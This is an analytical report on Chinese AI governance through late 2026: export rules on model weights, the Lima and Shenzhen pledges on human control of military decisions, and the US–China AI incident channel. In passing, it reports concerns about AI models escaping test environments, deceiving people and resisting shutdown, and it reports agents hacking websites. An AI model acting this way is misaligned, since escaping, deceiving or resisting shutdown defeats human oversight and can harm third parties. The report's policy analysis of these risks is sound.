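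That number means outsiders can't check whether the companies kept their commitments. It doesn't prove that they broke them, because they promised to test their models but made no promise to publish the results, and some of the models are probably older than the commitments. These are political pledges at best, and a company that skips the tests faces no penalty.

### "AI Plus" and the pressure to adopt AI

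While regulators were writing about loss of control, the State Council, China's cabinet, was telling the whole country to use more AI. In August 2025 it issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called "AI Plus". The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and it encourages open-source AI.

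The Chinese text sets a target of over 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. The New York Times described this as AI penetrating 70 per cent of Chinese society, which is broader than the target. Like the 2017 plan, the text's opening section gives numbers and dates for growth but only the phrase "secure and controllable" for safety.

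The programme conflicts in particular with caution about agents, which officials are supposed to spread quickly and also keep under control. To do both, they restrict AI where an accident would be most serious and allow it elsewhere, as they did with OpenClaw. They also let companies experiment under supervision. The third version of the framework recommends regulatory "sandboxes", which give companies room to make mistakes and correct them. OhmyNews reports that this version also includes conditions for exempting companies from liability.

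Officials also deny that safety and development conflict much. The state institute CAICT argued in a January 2026 report that AI Plus would succeed only with a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development. The state economic planners, whose main job is growth, helped write the agent policy, and in November 2026 they promised to speed up new safety standards and ethical guidelines. That makes safety part of the growth programme, but it also gives the planners a say in how strict the standards are.

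The government also tries to limit public anger about AI. In December 2025 the Beijing authorities published a ruling that companies could not dismiss workers on the grounds that AI had replaced them. After more than a hundred robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan in March 2026, stranding some passengers for up to two hours, senior officials met to discuss such incidents. According to The New York Times, censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, which makes it harder for the public to judge the risks.

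The government dropped the general AI law from its agenda in 2024, which fits this preference for flexible measures. Xi asked for better laws in 2025 and 2026, but The Standard's September 2026 account of Chinese regulation lists only duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. TC260 still describes a legal system for AI as something to build. Standards are easier to revise than a law, which is an advantage with a technology that changes every few months, but they are also easier to relax when they get in the way of growth.

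A government adviser told The Economist that if the party had to choose, it would put its technological goals first, because winning the AI race was a matter of "life or death".

### Testing and open models since July 2026

Kendra Schaefer predicted more testing before release and stricter limits on publishing models. Four months later, there had been some movement toward both, mostly through draft rules and companies' own decisions.

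Officials became more specific about the danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. China has some capacity to test for such abilities. In 2025 CAICT examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high-risk, partly out of concern that non-experts could easily obtain complete attack code. But no published Chinese rule is known to require every frontier model to pass a test for dangerous abilities before release.

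#### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights or core code of a large model that meets any of three conditions. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) The conditions are:

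- Training the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations. The largest Chinese models so far have used about a fifth of that.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did in October, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- The model is in the world's top ten on public rankings of performance, safety, training efficiency, number of uses or other measures.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, but a temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. On 22 October a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The authorities seem to treat open release as a kind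 of export, and they let these two companies go ahead. The export rules would not affect foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app.

None of the three conditions measures danger directly. A harmless model could need a licence because many people use it, while a smaller model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not. Another part of the draft does address a specific danger: it would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ban would not cover use inside China, so the draft looks more like an attempt to protect Chinese know-how and keep cyber weapons from foreigners than a response to fear of losing control of AI.

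Commentators disagreed less than the headlines suggested. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. After the October draft, Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

#### What companies did

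Some companies acted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker abilities to attack computer systems (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. The proposed ban gave the companies a strong reason to do this, though Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more from its best model. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had carried out security reviews before its open release of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared.

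DeepSeek's written policy went furthest. In a report published in late 2026, the company said it might withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a risky field unless its own analysis showed a margin of safety. It listed four risks: cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Actualno called the policy a direct result of China's changed attitude, including the third version of TC260's framework.

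Another likely source is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, since it has almost the same four categories and DeepSeek has many users abroad. The policy is still a more specific commitment than anything the Chinese government has required, but DeepSeek would judge for itself whether a model was safe enough.

### Do the rules follow Xi's concern?

Remler argues that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but is an instrument of political control. Much in the binding rules supports this. Chatbots must uphold socialist values, and the regulator keeps a central registry of public AI products. But he exaggerates. In one passage on the 2025 framework, he mentions the risks to social order and supply chains but omits those involving weapons and loss of human control. He also argues in the report that Chinese AI should be treated as a threat to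 the United States, so he has little reason to look for shared concerns.

Sheehan and Singer give a more convincing version. They find that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and to a lesser extent by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. They also think that technical experts are seriously preparing for larger risks. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, in DigiChina's forum on the keynote, similarly said that China places modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses mainly on the safety of applications.

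The timing supports this view. Regulators acted on chatbots when the chatbots might embarrass the party, on AI companions when users seemed to be growing dependent on them, and on OpenClaw when people lost data. The export draft protects an industry in which China has become strong. Each of these rules makes sense even if Xi is not worried about AI escaping human control, and none required him to sacrifice growth to prevent that.

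Xi's words have probably affected the voluntary documents more than the binding rules. In the voluntary documents, officials now discuss deception and resistance to shutdown under principles he has endorsed. His words could still affect binding rules through the mandatory standard for agents. If the standard makes developers show that people can stop an agent that tries to avoid being stopped, and keeps agents that fail off the Chinese market, it will be the first Chinese rule known to penalize developers commercially for failing to guard against the danger Xi described.

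## Promises to keep humans in charge of military decisions

China's AI rules for companies do not apply to the armed forces. Xi has come closest to accepting limits on military AI in two understandings with American presidents. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, he and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding about military decisions in general. Both governments published the Lima understanding, but only American officials have described the Shenzhen one.

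### The Lima statement

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi recognised "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, so it would also rule out an automatic trigger that doesn't use AI.

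The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the point came in the last sentence of the summary's main body and suggested that this might reflect Beijing's reluctance. Still, anyone who wants to hold China to the promise can cite China's own summary.

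Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had set a more ambitious goal in a June 2023 speech. He wanted a global accord that AI could never authorize the use of nuclear weapons without a human taking part in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear weapons that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. Biden's team then hoped for progress on nuclear weapons and AI at his summit with Xi near San Francisco. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* says the two sides did not even set up formal discussions on the subject and left the matter to Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

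The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, did not help much. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, wrote that both governments sent mid-level officials and neither expected results. It proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Reuters reporters Renshaw and Hunnicutt did not believe that the talks had touched on nuclear decisions (*Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*).

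In July Beijing suspended the nuclear talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. At a summit in Seoul in September, it declined to sign a declaration that included human control of nuclear weapons. When a journalist in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed China's mind in the two months since, he replied that he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

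#### Why China agreed to this and not to more

The Lima statement was probably possible because it did not require China to disclose figures, admit inspectors or change its forces. Arms control could have required China to reveal or limit a nuclear arsenal that is much smaller than the American one and still growing. Lawfare points out that the United States had already committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions, so Beijing was not being asked to go first. *China says no to AI powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) adds that a White House memorandum had repeated this commitment for American agencies a month before the summit.

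Xi also had his own reasons to agree. He has purged most of his Central Military Commission, so he is unlikely to let a subordinate, let alone a computer, launch a nuclear weapon without his order. He gave up little by having a friendly last meeting with Biden, and if Trump later abandoned the statement, Beijing could blame Washington.

Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that even this agreement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and he has said they tend to see any proposed limit as a trap. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China's agreement exposed a difference with its partner. Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look difficult, but China's refusal to sign in Seoul supports his account.

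Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the AI talks modest and the nuclear statement their most significant advance. Sullivan told journalists in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He presented the statement as a first principle the two countries could build on.

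### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC about their understanding on "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has his words. Bessent phrased the promise in three ways during the interview, and they do not mean the same thing:

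- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first covers every military decision, though it oddly implies that the AI makes the decision and a person is merely involved. The second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch of a major operation, so it might not apply to the hundreds of decisions that follow.

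Xinhua's account is more general. It says Xi told Trump that their countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (translation in Rediff, 2026). The longer version in HotNews.ro's Romanian report *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds a call for more communication and coordination. Neither version mentions military decisions.

Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, when he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. The phrase goes back to his 2023 initiative on AI governance. The Chinese summary doesn't mention any new promise by Xi in Shenzhen.

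Trump's own account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). At a press conference he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Frudd asked the White House for details and had received none by publication. During the same visit Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

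#### Has Beijing confirmed it?

China had not publicly confirmed the agreement by the end of November. VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent was at least partly right when he said in September that China had agreed to a formal channel for AI safety incidents, including an emergency hotline. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm this and referred journalists to earlier statements and the responsible departments, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* (2026). But soon afterwards Li Yan's *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026) listed a channel for AI incidents among the results of that month's summit. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute of a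 Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security.

Most likely, Xi agreed with a general remark about human control and Bessent made it more specific. Or Xi may have accepted the military version in private and seen no need to publish it. Treasury Secretaries do not usually announce military understandings, and the Chinese officials Bessent normally deals with work on trade. Confirmation from China's defence ministry would be much stronger evidence than another interview with Bessent. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gave them an early chance to put the promise in writing.

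### China's record in international forums

China has supported human control of weapons for years, but mostly in terms that don't restrict its own programmes. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. In the paper, China asked countries not to seek absolute military superiority through AI, to keep weapons under human control and to hold people responsible for their use. But it allowed the amount of human involvement to vary with the weapon and the battlefield, and it didn't ask countries to give up any type of weapon.

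The defence ministry stated this position more forcefully in March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He warned that this risked "technological runaway" and a future like that in *The Terminator*. Jiang was attacking the United States, so his remarks are weak evidence of restraint in China. But they are the closest public Chinese statement to what Bessent reported, and they came from the ministry that speaks for the armed forces.

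At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under its definition, a weapon counted as fully autonomous only if it was lethal, acted without any human intervention during its whole task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn to exceed what its makers expected. This definition excludes a drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch, and covers only weapons that few armies would want.

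In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have the five features, from "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control. It abstained the following year when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres went much further in November 2026, saying that countries must ban the use and spread of such weapons, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account mentions a ban on any weapon.

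China endorsed the joint text at the first summit on responsible military AI but not at the next two. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States in endorsing a general call to action. It did not sign the Seoul declaration in September 2024, although Fortune (2024) described that text as non-binding. About a third of the participating countries signed a declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but China and the United States did not.

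The wording may explain why China rejected the Seoul text and accepted the Lima one two months later. The Seoul text called for "human control and involvement for all actions" critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. That could include software that analyses radar signals and warns of an attack. In Lima, Xi agreed only to human control over the decision itself. China may also have been reluctant to sign a text that American allies had drafted, since it prefers to set such rules at the UN.

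### An officer with two minutes

A simple case shows how much the wording matters. Suppose two countries are fighting at sea. One side's AI system combines satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and classifies a truck on the enemy's coast as a missile launcher about to fire. It recommends striking it with a conventional missile. An officer has two minutes to decide. She sees a map, a blurred image and the words "95 per cent confidence", and approves the strike.

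| Wording | Does her approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Lima: human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The promise does not apply, because the missile is conventional |
| Bessent: humans "involved" in any military decision | Yes, even if she checked nothing |
| Bessent: AI not "autonomous" for major military actions | Yes, and if the strike isn't "major", nobody needed to ask her |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Yes, and a general who ordered the campaign a week earlier may already have satisfied it |
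| Xi: AI "remains under human control" | Unclear, because it depends on whether she could realistically have refused |
| Jiang: AI must not "excessively affect war decisions" | Probably not, if she had little else to go on |

In two minutes, an officer can look at the image again or ask one question by radio, but cannot find out why the system classified the truck as a launcher. If the system makes 200 recommendations a day and its 95 per cent figure is accurate, about ten will be wrong, and those ten may look as convincing as the rest. An officer who has seen the system proved right all week will tend to approve its recommendations.

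Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on advice from AI. He also thought analysts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

The officer could also count as "involved" if the system fires after two minutes unless she objects. If her radio fails, the strike goes ahead. A stricter definition would require her approval before every strike, evidence independent of the AI's recommendation, and enough time to examine it. If time ran out before she approved, the system would not fire.

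"Major" is just as hard to define. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Chinese commanders might take even a single missile fired at a truck carrying a DF-26 as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. A definition based on the number of weapons or troops would miss this case, but one based on the target could count any strike on missile launchers, early-warning systems or national command posts as major.

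Governments would still need an exception for defence. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. No navy is likely to give these up, and the word "major" may be there partly to exempt them. The two governments would also have to settle whether a cyberattack that cuts power to a city counts as a military action, since Bessent's wording does not specify this.

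### What the promises cost China

The Lima statement requires China to give up very little today, but it could require more later. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. Leaders would then have only minutes to decide, which would make automation more attractive. The statement would still allow AI to detect the attack and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

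Keeping to the Shenzhen understanding could put China's military at a much greater disadvantage. Chinese officers expect "intelligentized" warfare to favor the side that decides faster, and Liao also sees faster decisions as an aim of the military's use of AI. In a war over Taiwan, jamming could cut the links between drones and their operators. A rule that required informed approval of every strike would ground those drones or make them much less useful. Under a looser rule, an operator who launched a swarm would count as "involved", and the military could carry on as planned.

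Li describes competition in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither country will pause alone for fear of losing the initiative in military AI and other fields. American plans give Chinese officers a reason to agree with him. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Bessent wanted the United States to stay ahead in the AI competition and presented the military understanding as separate from it. Beijing is unlikely to accept a strict definition of human control unless Washington does too.

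### Could anyone check?

Neither promise includes a way to check that the other side keeps it, and adding one would be hard. Sullivan agrees with Kissinger and Allison that AI is much harder to inspect than missiles. A satellite can photograph a launcher, but it can't show whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. An inspector who saw an approval button could not be sure it would work the same way after the next software update. Both countries also guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else, because a rival who understood them could try to disable them.

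As a weaker measure, each government could publish its rules on who must approve which kinds of strike, and explain them to the other's officers. The two governments could also agree to keep records of AI recommendations and human approvals, and to answer questions after an accident. A government could lie about all of this, but it would have to train thousands of officers in rules that contradicted its public ones, and some of them might reveal the deception. China has published no such rules on AI, so outsiders currently cannot check its conduct against them.

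### Risks outside war

The promises also barely cover catastrophes that begin outside the armed forces. Even if a government kept both, a terrorist could use a chatbot to design a pathogen, or a company could lose control of a model in its own laboratory. Sullivan lists both dangers among those the two countries still need to discuss. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that they start with how to test models for extreme risks, for instance by comparing how their testers get models to misbehave. Such talks would address these dangers more directly than promises about military decisions.

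The Lima statement is particularly weak evidence that Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI. Only six months earlier, Chinese delegates in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic question, and Xi could accept human control of nuclear weapons without changing that view. By November 2026 he had publicly warned about loss of control. His remark to Trump in Shenzhen was about keeping AI in general under human control, so it covers civilian accidents, which Bessent's version leaves out. But Bessent at least described something a military should not do, while Xi did not say what a Chinese general or company should do differently.

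## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments announced the agreement in writing, so it is better documented than the military understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting two months later. The channel could help with civilian accidents, which promises about weapons do not cover. But neither government has published rules for it, and it is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place.

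### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The two governments had tried holding talks on AI once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. These officials could explain their governments' positions but had little power to change them.

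The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegates wanted to discuss American export controls. Participants later recalled that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic question.

No second round followed under Biden, and neither government fully explained why in public. Most likely, China mainly wanted to discuss chip controls, which Washington regarded as a matter of national security and would not bargain over, while the United States mainly wanted to discuss dangers that Chinese officials thought remote. Those officials had little reason to return for another such discussion. Relations also got worse that summer, when Beijing suspended nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, and Biden left office eight months after the Geneva meeting.

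### From the May summit to the New York talks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Little on the public record connects the Beijing summit with the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry later said that the "important consensus" of the two leaders had guided its negotiators, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "Important consensus" is a stock phrase, and the ministry didn't specify whether the consensus included AI. When a journalist asked on 7 September whether AI talks would take place within weeks, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were communicating about AI.

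The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in only one sentence, at the end. The next day Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents. He added that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen about two months later, Phoenix TV reported. When Trump and Xi held their summit talks on 24 September, they endorsed what their officials had already settled.

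The commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. The Geneva meeting came earlier, outside that mechanism, and the move to the trade mechanism was a real change. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and has far more authority than the diplomat who went to Geneva, but his field is the economy, not technology or cybersecurity.

Putting AI under trade also made it part of a package. Mint lists the dialogue as one item in an eight-point consensus that included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a new trade council. Beijing wanted the trade items, and it may have accepted the AI items partly because they required little of it. Its acceptance of the package therefore doesn't show that Chinese leaders had come to share American worries about AI.

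### What each government published

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese statement followed the next day. The American wording in this table comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), Mint and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

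| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

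The first four rows match so closely that officials had probably negotiated the wording, but the last row shows a real disagreement. Trump wrote on social media that Xi and almost everyone else "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it attached importance to the American position and that everyone could discuss the wording further as the technology developed. This was a polite refusal to adopt Trump's term, and Chinese officials went on using their own.

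The dispute makes little difference as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but it could matter if the two governments ever used the phrase in a joint definition of an incident. To most English speakers it suggests only the most powerful systems, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that a cheap hacking agent did not qualify.

### What an incident channel does

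An incident channel is for a government that can see harm from an AI system but doesn't know whether anyone intended it, or who. Suppose AI agents break into the control system of an American power company, and investigators trace them to servers in Shanghai. The Chinese military, a criminal gang or a foreign customer renting the servers may have sent them, or a Chinese company may have lost control of a test. Without a reliable contact in Beijing, American officials have to guess, and they may retaliate for an accident.

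With a channel, an American official tells a Chinese official what the investigators have seen. The Chinese official then finds whoever runs the servers, has the agents stopped and passes on what the power company needs for repairs. If the Chinese side discovers the escape first, it can warn the American side before the agents do any damage.

A similar incident has already happened, though not between the United States and China. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, called a hotline "a step in the right direction". He thought it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would otherwise assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

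Even a government that had ordered an attack would call it an accident, so the caller needs to offer something the other side can check, such as the name of the company, records of what the agents did, or a time at which they will stop.

The published texts leave out most of what officials would need to use the channel. They do not define "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. If the definition is narrow, the channel might never be used. A very broad definition would include ordinary cyberattacks with some AI help, which each country accuses the other of carrying out.

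The hardest case is an accident that has not yet harmed anyone abroad, such as a model that escapes its test environment but stays inside the company's network. An early warning would be most useful then, but the government concerned would also have the strongest motive to keep quiet. The Chinese government might not know about the accident, because it is unclear whether companies must report such events to their regulator.

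It is also not known who would answer a call. The people who lead the dialogue work on trade and finance, and they would have to pass a call on to a cyber or security agency. Even an existing line does not guarantee an answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither government has explained which line officials should use if AI agents enter a military network.

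Neither text sets a deadline for a warning or a reply. A warning within a day might be soon enough if a model were stolen, but AI agents spreading through a network could do most of their damage in an hour. As Berkowitz notes, it isn't clear what kinds of notification each side would give, and a government could comply with the published wording without ever sending one.

### The November exchange

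Bessent set out the fullest agenda for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command".

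An exchange on testing would be worthwhile and resembles what the Carnegie Endowment proposed in May. However, in its September statement, China promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits.

Chinese officials said very little about the next round. On 8 October a journalist asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning told him to ask the department in charge. In November the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed a round for the 27th, under the trade mechanism, but it named no official as the source of that date. On 19 November the commerce ministry described recent contacts with Washington, including a video meeting of the new trade council. The Global Times report on that briefing, *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, does not mention an AI round.

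Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that day. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told reporters afterwards that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

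The formal round may have taken place on the 27th, but no public account of it is known. Four days earlier, Brookings held an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. Specialists evidently still saw both as unfinished. The officials may instead have postponed the round, or the two governments may have counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange. If they did count it, the exchange took place at the highest level, and its only confirmed result on AI was a promise of more cooperation.

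### Xi's call for control and Trump's refusal to slow down

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post to mean that Trump still opposed guardrails. It described the White House event as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could threaten humanity.

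The contrast made Xi look like the more careful leader, which helps China when it recruits members for WAICO or sells models to governments that worry about accidents. He did not have to give anything up for this. Trump's position also spared him the awkward choice of accepting or refusing an American proposal for a joint limit.

Chinese diplomats also used the language of cooperation to attack American restrictions. Keeping chips from China is harder to justify if AI belongs to everyone. On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting Americans for more dialogue on AI and, in the same passage, opposed the excessive use of security arguments, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later, when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity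 and that nobody should form "closed, exclusive" circles.

Xi offered no known limit on China's own development. In his published remarks to Trump, he did not propose to delay a model, cap the size of training runs or let foreigners inspect a laboratory. His sentence in Washington applied equally to both countries and set no standard by which to judge whether either had complied. It was even less specific than his July keynote in Shanghai, which called for monitoring and emergency response. Few leaders, though, would offer to hold back their own industry while standing next to a rival who had just refused to do so.

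By November the difference between the two leaders had narrowed. In Shenzhen Trump still rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but he added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump thought both leaders wanted regulation. If Trump follows this with a proposal, Xi will have to show which controls he would accept.

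### Chinese answers to the calls for a slowdown

Leaders of American AI companies and prominent scientists called for slower frontier development in 2026, but no senior Chinese official is known to have agreed. In September, Chinese officials and state media responded by citing China's voluntary safety framework, blaming Washington's fixation on winning and warning of foreign adversaries.

Li Yan, of the think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, gave the most informative answer. She compared AI competition to a prisoner's dilemma, implying that both countries might gain from a joint pause. The usual solution to such a dilemma is an agreement that each side can verify, but Li is not known to have proposed one.

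Some Chinese scientists have been more sympathetic, but the best known, Huang Tiejun and Andrew Yao, stated their fears well before 2026.

Chinese officials also had no American government proposal to answer. Executives, researchers and a few politicians were asking for restraint, and Trump opposed them. Some of the executives had recently argued the opposite. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, paid for an advertisement in 2025 urging Trump to win "the AI War". VOA reports that on 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. He may well have changed his mind for good reasons, but a suspicious official in Beijing could still conclude that Americans started arguing for caution once they were ahead.

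### What stands in the way of more than talks

#### Chips

Export controls were one reason the Geneva talks failed. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rule also covers data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent leads both the AI dialogue and a department that helped draft the restrictions Beijing most resents.

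China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none, though he conceded that the Chinese would then make their own. Bessent told CNBC that there were few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China can buy with a licence, because China was building its own industry, according to The Straits Times.

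Beijing kept talking despite the controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further restrictions. Xi therefore had a reason to keep Trump friendly, and agreeing to discuss AI was an easy way to do so. This makes the dialogue more likely to survive the chip dispute, but it suggests that Beijing's interest in the dialogue depends partly on what happens with chip restrictions.

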